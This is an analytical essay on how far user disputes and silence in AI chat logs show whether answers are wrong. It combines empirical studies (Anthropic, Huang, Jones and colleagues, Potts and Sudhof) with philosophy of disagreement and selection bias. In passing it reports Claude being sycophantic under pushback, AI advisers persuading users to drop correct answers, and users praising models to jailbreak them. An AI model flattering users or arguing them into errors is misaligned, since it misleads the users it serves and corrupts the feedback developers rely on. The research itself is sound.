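These figures could easily pass for evidence that practised users push back more, but they compare conversations rather than people. The same person might spend an hour revising a cover letter with Claude and then accept its first suggestion for dinner. Longer conversations also offer more opportunities to question something. If every follow-up message had a 3% chance of questioning Claude's reasoning, whoever wrote it, a conversation with six follow-ups would be 5.6 times as likely to include such a message as a conversation with one:

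$$\frac{1 - 0.97^{6}}{0.03} \approx 5.6$$

The 3% and the six are invented, and Anthropic doesn't report how long the two groups of conversations were. The example shows only that a ratio of this size can arise without any difference between users. The two behaviours also overlap in meaning, because refusing to accept the first response is close to questioning it. Anthropic describes questioning the model's reasoning as asking it to explain its rationale, which a curious user may do without doubting the answer.

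Anthropic also looked at the 12.3% of conversations that produced artifacts, its name for outputs such as code, documents and interactive tools. Users gave more direction in these conversations. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the model's reasoning (3.1 points). Anthropic suggests that work that looks finished may not seem to need questioning, that accuracy may matter less in these tasks than appearance or function, or that people may test the output somewhere else. If a finished look makes people less critical, they dispute errors in such work less often than they should, whereas people who test code elsewhere may fix the errors without telling Claude.

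None of this shows whether experienced users dispute AI answers more than new users do. Anthropic says it plans to compare the two groups and warns that its sample probably leans towards early adopters who are already comfortable with AI.

Other research gives reasons to expect either result. Some participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* had expected ChatGPT to be highly accurate and grew cautious after noticing errors. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, however, starts from the hypothesis that people who have used language models before will accept their arguments more readily.

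Jones and colleagues' results may explain when each applies. They varied whether the AI adviser had been right or wrong in earlier discussions. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they later accepted arguments 67% of the time from an AI that had always been right and 21% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so their experience had not helped them judge the AI. Trust tended to start high and fall only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

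If the same is true outside the laboratory, heavy use would make people more sceptical only where errors come to light. A programmer whose code crashes finds out within minutes that the AI was wrong, and after many crashes may question everything it writes. Someone who asks factual questions all day may never discover which answers were false. Heavy users of coding agents could then come to dispute answers more often, while heavy users of a general chatbot stayed as trusting as when they started. This is a guess based on experiments in which each participant had only five discussions.

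Heavy users can account for most disputes even if they are no more critical than anyone else. Suppose one person has 100 conversations a month, ten others have two each, and all eleven dispute something in a tenth of their conversations. The heavy user sends ten disputes a month, and the others send two in total. A developer who counts disputes instead of people would mostly be measuring one person's opinions.

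### Motivation

Keeping only one conversation per person removes that problem, but people still differ in what they want from the answer. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million conversations in March and April 2026 and kept one per user, leaving about 639,000. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Users pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas such as health, careers and money.

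One possible reason users push back more on relationship advice is that they often want a particular answer. A man who describes a quarrel with his girlfriend may hope to hear that she was unreasonable. But Claude hears only one side of the quarrel, so it may also misjudge relationships more often than pensions, and the user, who was there, is entitled to correct it. Anthropic didn't check how often the users who pushed back were right. It also counted as pushback some messages that hardly dispute anything, such as a flood of one-sided detail.

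Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic attributes this to training Claude to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure after hearing one side of a story. But part of the gap may come from the measure, because the sycophancy classifier partly measured whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude can only fail that test if somebody challenges it. If pushing back sometimes works, people who want agreement have a reason to do it, which matters if developers train models on the resulting conversations.

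Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, separates being contradicted from being given a wrong answer. In WildChat conversations from April 2023 to July 2025, Huang found 868 replies in which the assistant clearly challenged a position the user had stated as their own, and 953 in which it clearly endorsed one. Among users who wrote back, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A language model then judged whether the assistant's position was correct, which gives separate pushback rates for correct and incorrect challenges and for correct and incorrect endorsements.

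| What the assistant did | Assistant judged correct | Assistant judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's position | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% |

Users pushed back about 12 points more often when the assistant contradicted them, whether or not it was right, but only about 5 points more often when it was wrong. A user who writes "It's due on 31 January, isn't it?" will probably accept a yes, even if the deadline has moved, and is more likely to object to a no, even if it is correct. People seem to defend positions they have already taken, and many errors go undisputed because they match what the user thought.

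The comparison has several weaknesses. Huang didn't assign challenges at random, and users who provoke them may be more argumentative to begin with. Language models did all the labelling. When a different model judged the correctness of 144 challenges, correctness mattered more, with pushback after 14% of the correct challenges and 27% of the incorrect ones. The rate of 20.5% applies only to very clear challenges, and in a random sample of 50 challenges it was around 8 to 10%. Real users were slightly more likely to leave without replying after a challenge, and those who left may include some of the people who objected most strongly.

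Motives also affect what users praise, so praise can mean different things on different services. Liu and colleagues found that user messages that led to positive feedback scored slightly higher for toxic language than random ones. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing improper requests. Many of the praised exchanges in the LMSYS data were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules, and users complimented the model to encourage it. In WildChat, where people used the models for everyday tasks, the requests that earned praise were the best written on average.

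Liu and colleagues found little sign that users tend to complain when a model refuses. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in every group they sampled, and they were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback.

High stakes give people good reason to check AI answers more carefully. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 116 respondents said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes. One was a pharmacist who double-checked a document because an error could have led to her suspension. But 55 saw no need for critical thinking on trivial tasks, 44 said they lacked the time, and 11 considered it someone else's job. One of those 11 used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left the checking to colleagues.

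Experimental evidence is consistent with this. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, participants who were paid for accuracy asked the AI for advice less often, withheld judgement somewhat more often and gave more accurate answers. The researchers conclude that AI access changes people's willingness to use their own judgement but not their ability to do so. The payments only partly reversed the effect of AI access, and the study measured answers rather than objections. Still, disputes probably over-represent questions on which the user had something to lose. Someone facing a late-filing penalty has more reason to check a tax date than a student writing an essay about the tax system.

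### Regions, languages and communities

Anthropic compared how often the behaviours in its Fluency Index appeared in English, French, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and German conversations. The rates of most behaviours varied by three percentage points or fewer between languages. This is the most direct evidence on whether users of different languages question AI answers at different rates, and it counts against a large difference.

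A three-point gap between languages doesn't rule out a moderate difference between countries, because the significance of the gap depends on how common the behaviour is. For iteration and refinement, which appeared in 85.7% of conversations, three points is trivial. But if a behaviour appeared in 6% of conversations in one language and 9% in another, one group would be doing it 50% more often. Anthropic itself considered the 3.1-point drop in questioning in conversations with artifacts worth attention. Language is also a poor guide to where users live, since people in Madrid and Lima both write in Spanish. And everyone in the comparison had chosen to use Claude, so they may be more alike than the general populations of their countries are.

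Differences in who uses AI at all are larger. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, compared each country's share of Claude use in November 2025 with its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark's share of use was 2.1 times its share of population, and this ratio was strongly correlated with GDP per person across countries. The gaps between countries had not narrowed since August 2025. Within the United States, five states had 38% of the working-age population but nearly half of all use, and use per person was higher in states with more computer and mathematical workers.

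People in different places also ask for different things. Coursework made up a larger share of use in the poorest countries, and personal matters a larger share in rich ones. If Claude gave the wrong deadline for a Danish tax form and made the same mistake for a much poorer country, the Danish error would probably reach more people relative to population and produce more disputes, even if Danes were no quicker to object.

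It is much less clear whether people in some cultures are slower to tell a chatbot that it is wrong, though research on shoppers gives some reason to expect it. In *Recognizing Cross-cultural Differences in Consumer Complaint Behavior and Intentions* (2001), Raymond Liu and Peter McClure surveyed consumers in South Korea and the United States. Dissatisfied people in the more collectivist culture were less likely to complain to the seller and more likely to act privately, such as by telling friends. But complaining to a shop assistant risks embarrassing somebody, and a chatbot can't be embarrassed, so the difference might shrink or vanish. The similar rates in Anthropic's six languages are consistent with that possibility but don't establish it.

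Unequal reporting between neighbourhoods has been easier to measure for city services than for AI. Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg (2024), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports of problems such as fallen trees. A city that receives few reports from a district can't tell whether few trees fell there or few residents reported them. The researchers solved this by using duplicate reports. Once someone has reported a fallen tree, the tree is known to exist, so the speed at which further reports arrive shows how readily people in that area report problems. They applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and more than 900,000 in Chicago, and found substantial differences between neighbourhoods, including along socioeconomic lines.

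The same could be true of AI users, with errors going unreported for longer in some communities. But anyone walking past can see a fallen tree, so differences in reporting come mostly from how many people pass by and how willing they are to report it. AI users also have to recognise that an answer, such as a tax date, is wrong before they can dispute it. If communities differ in how much their members know about tax, the gap in disputes could be wider than the gap in tree reports. It could be narrower if people find it easier to contradict a chatbot than to contact a city office. The studies of AI use don't report disputes by neighbourhood, income or ethnic group, so they provide no direct evidence of whether the gap is wider or narrower.

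Lee and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, age or type of occupation in whether people reported thinking critically about AI output. However, only 7 of their 319 respondents were 55 or older, so the survey provides little evidence about older users. It also left out everyone who used AI at work less than once a week.

A developer could try to fill these gaps by having language models play users from different groups, but the models behave too differently from people. Huang tried this with the WildChat conversations, asking models to write the user's next message. The main simulator, a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time after both challenges and endorsements. Its pushback depended instead on whether the assistant's position was correct. After endorsements, it disputed 58% of those judged incorrect and 16% of those judged correct, while real users disputed 12% and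 7%. In one conversation, the real user repeated a mistaken argument about black holes that the assistant had just endorsed, but the simulator playing that user corrected it. Some other models responded to challenges and endorsements more as real users do, but pushed back far too often, in one case after 50% of challenges, compared with 21% for real users. Huang also cites earlier research in which simulated customers differed less from group to group than real customers did, so simulated users could make communities look more alike than they are.

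## What the silence of other users shows

In the tax form example, 300 people object to the date and 19,700 don't. Whether those 19,700 count as support for 31 January depends on why each of them wrote nothing, and there are at least five common reasons.

| Silent user | What happened | What a developer could conclude, knowing this |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | An accountant sees that the date is right and closes the chat | The answer is right |
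| Unaware | A first-time filer has no idea when the form is due and writes the wrong date in a diary | The answer is wrong |
| Deferential | A user remembers reading that the deadline had moved but assumes the chatbot knows better | The answer may be wrong, depending on how good the user's memory is |
| Doubtful | A user suspects the date and checks the tax office's website instead of replying | The answer may be wrong, much as if the user had disputed it |
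| Departed | A user loses patience and takes the question to another chatbot | Something about the service failed, though perhaps not the date |

In all five cases, the log contains a question, an answer and no objection. Satisfied and unaware users may even have had the same experience. Someone who knows nothing about the tax deadline believes the date they are given, and whether they count as satisfied or unaware depends only on whether the tax office has moved it. A survey that asked people if they were happy with the answer couldn't distinguish these two groups, but it could identify deferential and doubtful users, who had thoughts that the log doesn't record.

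### The argument from silence

People who treat silence as support for an answer are relying on an argument like this:

1. If the answer were wrong, users would object.
2. Users have not objected.
3. So the answer is probably right.

The second premise goes beyond what the developer knows, which is only that no objection reached the data. Some users may have complained on social media, or in a few words that the detector missed. But the argument depends mainly on the first premise, which is that users notice errors and write back when they do. Unaware users are counterexamples to the first part of that premise, and doubtful and departed users are counterexamples to the second. Deferential users are partly counterexamples to both, since they notice a conflict but decide that they must be mistaken.

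### Whether people who disagree speak up

Philosophers have debated when silence amounts to assent. In *Conversational Pressure* (2020), Sanford Goldberg defends a principle known as No Silent Rejection. As Klieber states it in *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (2024), people in a cooperative conversation may expect by default that a listener who stays silent after a claim hasn't rejected it. Goldberg reasons that conversation is a joint activity, and that listeners who silently reject a claim withhold something the others need. The others may then form a false belief about the listener's opinion, and perhaps about the matter itself. He adds that people do read silence this way. He lists ten languages that have a proverb to that effect, and some organisations adopt a proposal if nobody objects. When a conversation is meant to exchange reliable information, he thinks others may assume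 that a silent listener believes the claim.

A developer can't simply apply this principle to chats with an AI, because Goldberg's reason for speaking up mostly disappears there. If a colleague announces the wrong tax date at a meeting and you keep quiet, the others there may file late. In a private chat, your silence misleads nobody present, and you probably aren't thinking about the employees who might read the log. Goldberg also accepts that people aren't expected to object when doing so would hurt them, when the matter is too trivial to bother with, or when the exchange isn't a cooperative conversation. At least one of these exceptions would apply to many silences in a chat log.

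Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, argues that the principle fails between people too. She gives five reasons why people who disagree stay silent:

- Objections that others take seriously are a limited resource, so people save them for when they matter.
- People with little power or status may find objecting costly, futile or impossible.
- Some people are shy, and some cultures discourage open disagreement.
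- Silence has several functions, and can express disapproval as well as approval.
- People are often tired, busy or thinking about something else.

Lackey suspects that the last reason, preoccupation, is the most damaging to Goldberg's argument, because it is so common and so hard to see from outside. She says she can hardly tell when members of her own family are preoccupied. Goldberg can treat each reason as an exception, but Lackey replies that exceptions should be unusual, and that no conversation is entirely free of these reasons. Since people have so many reasons for silence, and others usually can't tell which one applies, she doubts that anyone can reasonably infer anything from silence in general.

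Some of her reasons apply to chatbots more than others. A chatbot can't sack a user for objecting, and it won't start ignoring someone who objects too often. But users can still be too tired to object or have other priorities. The difference in authority she describes between students and teachers also applies if users think the chatbot knows more than they do. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students' experience of relying on AI, reports that an assistant they trusted was sometimes confidently wrong and made some inexperienced students doubt their own knowledge. The paper compares this to gaslighting but notes that the AI has no malicious intent. These students are deferential users because they had some reason to object but the AI's confidence weakened it.

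Lackey adds in *The Duty to Object* that whether a person has to object depends partly on what others in the community do. Users of a popular chatbot could easily assume that somebody else has already reported an error, and if they all assume so, nobody reports it.

In a later chapter, *Silence Misinterpreted*, Goldberg accepts that under oppression, silence typically reflects many things other than acceptance. He still keeps the expectation that silence means acceptance as a starting assumption, partly because it helps explain why oppression is so pervasive and how silencing wrongs people. Both philosophers therefore agree that people often stay silent without accepting what was said, which is the point that matters most to a developer. They disagree about what people in a conversation have a right to assume, which doesn't affect how often the assumption is true.

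Other philosophers point out that silence can be a way of objecting. *Eloquent Silences* describes how hundreds of students at the University of California, Davis, protested in 2011 by sitting motionless and silent while a woman walked between them from a university building. *Silence, Dissent and Common Ground* (2021) proposes that people read silence as assent, suspended judgement or dissent depending on how cooperative the setting seems. But silent protest needs someone to see it, and a person who closes a browser tab has no audience.

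Closing the tab is closer to what the economist Albert Hirschman called exit. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he distinguished two responses to a decline in quality, leaving (exit) and complaining to try to improve things (voice). He argued that the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, are often the first to leave. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which lost their most dissatisfied customers to lorries and so escaped the pressure those customers would have applied.

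Leaving a chatbot is unusually easy, and some people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* had switched to another model. If Hirschman's pattern holds, a model that gets worse could eventually receive fewer disputes, because the users most likely to dispute its answers have left. The developer would see the dispute rate fall, just as if the answers had improved.

### Whether people notice

Even if every user who recognised an error reported it, silence would show only that the user had accepted the answer. For silence to be evidence that the answer was right, people would also have to accept right answers more readily than wrong ones. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this in experiments with advisers who argued for a particular answer. The first three experiments used 123, 128 and 420 undergraduates, and the fourth used 386 adults recruited online.

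In the first two experiments, participants had four discussions with an AI adviser that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In a fifth discussion, the adviser always disagreed with the participant and was as likely to be right as wrong. Participants in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each discussion, while those in the second never did. The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth discussion.

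| Adviser's record | Learned the correct answers | Never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

People who never learned the answers followed an adviser that had been wrong all four times as often as one that had been right all four times. The percentages are high partly because, for the last discussion, the researchers chose the question each participant was least sure of. They estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment.

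The third experiment ruled out that explanation, because its last discussion was about the question that each participant was most confident about and had answered correctly. So when participants got no feedback and their adviser had always been wrong, the 48% who gave in abandoned a correct answer they had been sure of. Across all conditions, 17% of participants who got only a one-line hint naming the wrong answer adopted it, compared with 42% of those who had a discussion, so a chatbot that can argue for its errors may draw fewer disputes than one that only states them.

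In the second experiment, participants estimated that the adviser that was always wrong had made more mistakes than the one that was always right (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they gave in to both equally often. Many also kept their disagreement to themselves. Across the four experiments, the adviser argued against the participant's first answer in 60% of discussions, but participants explicitly disagreed with the adviser in only 31% of all discussions. So in at least about half of the discussions where the two held opposite views, the participant never openly contradicted the adviser. Some may have asked probing questions instead, which could count as pushback. Even so, these people had volunteered to discuss the question, and someone who just wants a tax date has less reason to argue.

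In the experiments, acceptance was also only weak evidence that an answer was right. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 discussions in which an AI disagreed with the participant and its track record couldn't distort the comparison. Participants adopted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, so acceptance had a likelihood ratio (wrong to right) of 71/81, or about 0.88. For people who had been only 50% confident in their own answer, the researchers' model predicts a gap of about one percentage point between the two rates, which makes acceptance almost worthless as evidence. This may apply to many chatbot users, since people often ask a chatbot because they are unsure.

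These advisers were trying to persuade, and the participants had no financial reason to be accurate. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* avoids the first problem because its participants had access to AI advice but no opponent arguing with them. When nothing was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. The researchers infer that people gave up answers they knew, or could have worked out, for confident but wrong suggestions.

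Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had language models label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat to find failures that users didn't challenge. The models found a failure in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Another 12% were clearly visible, and 9% were a mixture. Some of the types of failure correspond to the kinds of silent user. In the "confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, as an unaware user would. In the "walkaway", the most common type, the user leaves abruptly without explanation.

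The 79% includes answers that missed what the user wanted, and a person who leaves abruptly may have got what they came for, so the figure doesn't estimate how often factual errors go unnoticed. The share was lower, at 50%, in conversations where the user wrote more than once. The two main labelling models agreed on 94% of cases (a kappa of 0.84) when both worked from the same summary of signals, but the kappa was 0.62 when they labelled the conversations directly.

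Potts and Sudhof used the first version of WildChat, which contains answers from 2023 and 2024, so they also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell considerably, and the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. No user saw the new answers, so nobody could have objected to them, and it was almost guaranteed that most failures would be invisible. The fall in failures is more informative, because it means that a silent user of a newer model is more likely to have received a good answer, however much evidence the silence itself provides.

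### The parallel with online reviews

Researchers have studied volunteered opinions for longer on shopping sites than in AI chats. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006), Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang found that Amazon ratings often pile up at the extremes. For 53% of the products, the distribution had two peaks instead of one in the middle. In a 2009 article, *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, they reported that when they asked everyone in a group to rate the same product, the ratings clustered around the middle. One of their explanations is that people with strong feelings about a product are more likely to review it than people who find it all right.

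Someone who treated the reviews as a fair sample would think opinion was sharply divided. The average rating could also mislead them, since it might describe a view that few reviewers hold. The researchers could see that most opinions were moderate only by asking people who hadn't volunteered.

The same may be true of an AI answer's tone or length, which most silent users probably find acceptable, but it isn't true of factual accuracy. Listeners know whether they enjoyed an album, but a user who reads a wrong tax date may not know it's wrong and may sincerely give the answer five stars. Surveying a random sample of silent users would reveal the views of those who doubted the answer or deferred to the AI. To find the errors that users didn't notice, someone has to check the answers in silent conversations.

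### How much one silence is worth

A silence has a likelihood ratio, just as a dispute does. It is the share of users who stay silent when the answer is wrong, divided by the share who stay silent when it is right:

$$\text{likelihood ratio of a silence} = \frac{1 - \text{reporting rate}}{1 - \text{false dispute rate}}$$

A ratio below 1 is evidence that the answer is right, and a lower ratio is stronger evidence. Suppose the hypothetical confident users from earlier, who reported 30% of wrong answers, also dispute 8% of right ones. The ratio for their silence is then 0.70/0.92, or 0.76. If the hypothetical deferential users, who reported 2% of wrong answers, dispute 0.5% of right ones, the ratio for their silence is 0.98/0.995, or 0.98.

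Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the tax date is wrong. Silence from one confident user lowers that to 7.8%, while silence from one deferential user lowers it only to 9.9%.

The invented numbers below divide the silent users into the five kinds, which the low rates don't distinguish. They match the 2% and 0.5% rates and assume 1,000 users shown a wrong answer and 1,000 shown a right one.

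| | Answer wrong | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 0 | 920 |
| Unaware | 650 | 0 |
| Deferential | 150 | 30 |
| Doubtful | 110 | 25 |
| Departed | 70 | 20 |
| All silent users | 980 | 995 |
| Users who dispute | 20 | 5 |

The two groups of silent users are almost the same size but contain very different people. If the developer could recognise the doubtful users among them, each one would be evidence against the answer with a ratio of 110/25, or 4.4, slightly more than the ratio of 4 for a dispute. But the log does not distinguish them from the users who believed the answer.

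Silence from many users can be informative even if each user's silence is very weak evidence. If 200 people see a wrong answer and each has a 2% chance of disputing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1.8%. If the answer is right and each has a 0.5% chance of disputing it anyway, the chance that nobody does is about 37%. Silence from all 200 is therefore about 21 times as likely if the answer is right. But this calculation assumes that the developer knows the reporting rate for this error and that people respond independently. If hardly anyone can detect the error, the reporting rate may be no higher than the false dispute rate, and silence from 200 users is then no more informative than silence from one.

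Silence can be evidence against an answer. When a wrong answer matches a popular misconception, few users will dispute it, and more may dispute the right one. If 3% of users would object to the wrong answer and 8% to the right one, one user's silence multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 0.97/0.92, or about 1.05.

Huang's pushback rates for real users allow a rough estimate of how much a lack of pushback shows about correctness. After challenges, users pushed back 19.3% of the time when the assistant was judged correct and 23.8% when it was judged incorrect. A reply without pushback was therefore 0.94 times as likely when the assistant was judged incorrect as when it was judged correct (0.762/0.807). This likelihood ratio was 0.95 after endorsements, and 0.85 on a smaller set of challenges where Huang used a second model to judge correctness. Even the lowest ratio would reduce a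 10% chance of error only to about 8.6%. All of these users replied, so users who left without replying may differ.

How much a user's silence reveals also depends on the user's skill with AI. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had language models rate users' skill in about 27,000 WildChat conversations and label the failures. After removing two large blocks of unusual conversations, they found failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. Of those failures, 22% were invisible (the user gave no sign of a problem) in the most skilled group and 86% in the least skilled. If nobody objected in the conversations that went well, the absence of a complaint lowers the chance of failure from 64% to 28% for the most skilled users, and from 24% to 21% for the least skilled.

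Some of that contrast arises because the models treated passive acceptance as a sign of low skill and critical engagement as a sign of high skill, so users who objected were more likely to be rated as skilled. Skilled users also attempted harder tasks, which is why 28% of the conversations in which they didn't complain had still failed, a higher share than among the least skilled users.

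## What a volunteered dispute is worth as evidence

One user's silence tells a developer very little about an answer. A dispute seems to tell much more, because somebody took the trouble to write it, and 300 disputes about one tax date seem to tell more still. The argument behind that impression has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many users dispute the answer.
2. Each of them is a competent judge of it.
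3. Their disputes fairly represent the views of everyone who saw it.
4. So the developer should become less confident that the answer is right.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument draws on the conciliatory view of disagreement, which is that people should move towards the opinion of an equally reliable judge who disagrees with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) sets out the standard example, from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in his head that each of them owes $43, and another, who is just as good at sums, gets $45. Christensen argues that the first friend should now think the two figures about equally likely. He and Adam Elga both defend versions of the Equal Weight View, on which an equally reliable person's opinion counts for as much as one's own. On this view, the first friend may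 discount the second's answer because she has been drinking, but not just because it differs from his.

Thomas Kelly had defended the opposite view in 2005, before Christensen published the restaurant example. He argued that someone's opinion shows how that person read the evidence but isn't further evidence about the disputed question, so counting both the opinion and the evidence behind it counts the same evidence twice. He later gave up that argument for a milder one, that people should weigh others' opinions together with the original evidence. For example, if two friends misread evidence that justifies only 30% confidence in a claim, and one is 70% confident and the other 90%, they are still badly wrong if they compromise on 80%.

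Kelly's later view fits the tax example. The tax office publishes the deadline, so checking its website gives better evidence than any number of disputes. But developers pool disputes because they can't look up every answer, so users' opinions are often the first evidence they get.

The premise that each user is a competent judge is doubtful. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who resisted a persuasive AI were only somewhat more likely to be right than people who gave in. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with chatbots, found that trust in chatbots helped participants when the chatbot's first answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The most sceptical users were better at escaping errors but worse at accepting good answers, and they are probably also the most inclined to object. Many users ask about things they don't know, so a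 developer has some idea who is better placed to judge. The encyclopedia suggests reacting as if two people were equals only when one has no idea which of them is better placed, so that suggestion, which might otherwise support the premise, doesn't apply here.

The disputes are not a fair sample even if every user is competent. Suppose all five friends do the sum, but only those who get something other than $43 speak up. The first friend, who got $43, hears one other answer, $45. If the other three silently got $43, four of the five sums agree, and he should be more confident than he was before anyone spoke. According to the encyclopedia, if disagreement from reliable people should lower someone's confidence, agreement from them should usually raise it. A chat log contains most of the disagreement that people voice but very little of the agreement.

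A supporter of the Equal Weight View can accept this objection. The reason for discounting the 300 disputes is that people who are content with an answer rarely write in, whether or not the deadline has moved.

Disputes may also share a source. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) notes that people don't always form their opinions independently, which makes it hard to say how much the number of people who hold an opinion should matter. If all 300 users remember last year's deadline, or read the same mistaken newspaper article, their disputes give the developer roughly one piece of evidence.

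### Eddington's fishing net

Collecting more disputes can't repair the fair-sample premise, because the method of collection makes them unrepresentative. Kotzen (2012), in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*, gives a version of the physicist Arthur Eddington's 1939 fishing-net example. Somebody wants to know whether a pond contains mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and catches a large fish in a net whose holes are too big to hold a small one. The catch looks like evidence that most of the fish are large only if the person overlooks the holes. The net would have brought up a large fish from either kind of pond, so the catch is not evidence of which kind it is.

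Bradley points out in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* that every sample is drawn by some particular method. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives mail surveys and preserved trading records as examples of methods that reach only part of what they are meant to describe. Chat logs are also incomplete, because they record objections but miss the verdicts of most satisfied users. A developer therefore learns nothing from the fact that nearly all the recorded verdicts on the tax date are negative.

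Volunteered disputes can still have value as evidence. Kotzen changes the story so that a research assistant who knows what is in the pond chooses the net, picking the one with large holes if the fish are mostly large and the one with small holes if they are mostly small. The caught fish still adds nothing once the net is known, but being handed the large-holed net is strong evidence that the fish are mostly large. Kotzen concludes that the way evidence was collected should itself count as evidence whenever the method depends on the thing in question.

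Users resemble the assistant, because whether they write in may depend on whether the answer is wrong. Kotzen's rule compares how probable the evidence and its collection are, taken together, under each hypothesis. For one user, the collection is that their verdict reached the data, and the evidence is that the verdict was negative:

$$\frac{P(\text{negative, recorded} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{negative, recorded} \mid \text{right})} = \frac{P(\text{negative} \mid \text{recorded, wrong})}{P(\text{negative} \mid \text{recorded, right})} \times \frac{P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{wrong})}{P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{right})}$$

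If the log records only objections, every recorded verdict is negative, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The second fraction, the reporting rate divided by the false dispute rate, is the likelihood ratio of a dispute. All the evidence therefore comes from the user having written at all.

Developers can get this wrong in two ways. If they treat the 300 disputes as a poll, they ignore how the disputes were selected. If they treat "this user chose to write" as mere background, they keep only the first fraction, get a ratio of 1, and would have to conclude that no dispute could count against an answer. Kotzen criticises other philosophers for a rule that leads to the second mistake in cases like the assistant's.

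The argument needs a new third premise, that users dispute answers of this kind more often when the answers are wrong than when they are right. This can be true even if the disputes aren't a fair sample and some users aren't competent. The more the reporting rate for wrong answers exceeds the false dispute rate for right ones, the further the developer's confidence should fall.

### Two extreme users

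A user who disputes every answer has a reporting rate and a false dispute rate of 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and their objection to the tax date is no evidence that it is wrong. A user who objects only to real errors has a false dispute rate of zero, so a single objection from them proves that the date is wrong, even if they report only one error in a hundred. With a reporting rate that low, their silence would be almost uninformative.

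Real people can come close to either extreme, and how close may depend on the subject. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes an expert on Italian comics who tested and challenged a chatbot until it made something up. An objection about comics from that person would be strong evidence of an error. Another user asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. If that user would have accepted a false claim that the vaccines were dangerous, they are more likely to object to a correct answer on this subject than to a false one, so their objection is evidence that the answer is right. The researchers also fact-checked a sample of 50. They found 12 responses that made factual claims, and 9 of those had at least one error. In two cases the user preferred the option with the most mistakes.

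A small share of users who dispute every answer can make everyone's disputes much weaker evidence if the developer can't tell who they are. Suppose 1% of users dispute everything, while the other 99% dispute 2% of wrong answers and no right ones. About 3% of readers then dispute a wrong answer and 1% dispute a right one, a ratio of about 3. If 5% of users dispute everything, the figures become 6.9% and 5%, and the ratio falls to about 1.4, even though the other 95% object only to real errors.

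A developer who could see each account's history might judge disputes better, since an objection from someone who has accepted hundreds of answers is stronger evidence of an error than one from someone who objects daily. But the history shows only how often a person objects. To find out how often they were right, the developer would have to check the answers they disputed and some of those they didn't.

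### What real users' disputes are worth

Unlike the frequency counts, Huang's study of WildChat conversations separates answers judged right from answers judged wrong. As reported earlier, among users who wrote back, 20.5% pushed back when the assistant had challenged a position they had stated, and 8.2% did so when it had endorsed one.

Language models did the labelling in several steps. A ranking program searched the conversations for likely challenges and kept the top 0.6%, while a second ranker and a GPT model searched for endorsements. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, then labelled the actual stance of each reply without access to the user's next message. An OpenAI model labelled that next message as pushback or not. After a challenge, a model also judged whether the assistant was right to disagree, and after an endorsement, whether the endorsed position was correct.

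The pushback labels are reasonable but incomplete. In five sets of 100 conversations, they agreed with a second model's labels at a kappa of 0.63 to 0.75. Human annotators of Liu and colleagues' data had also given a negative-feedback label to 88% of the messages that the labeller called pushback. But on a different public collection, the labeller found only about 45% of the disagreements.

The table converts Huang's rates into likelihood ratios. The last column assumes the developer saw one dispute after estimating a 10% chance that the assistant was wrong. The ranges are rough 95% intervals, calculated from Huang's intervals and sample sizes.

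| Situation | Disputed when judged right | Disputed when judged wrong | Likelihood ratio | Rough range | Chance of error after one dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant challenged the user | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.7 | 12% |
| Assistant endorsed the user's view | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 | 16% |
| Assistant challenged the user, second model's verdicts on correctness | 13.8% | 26.6% | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.8 | 18% |

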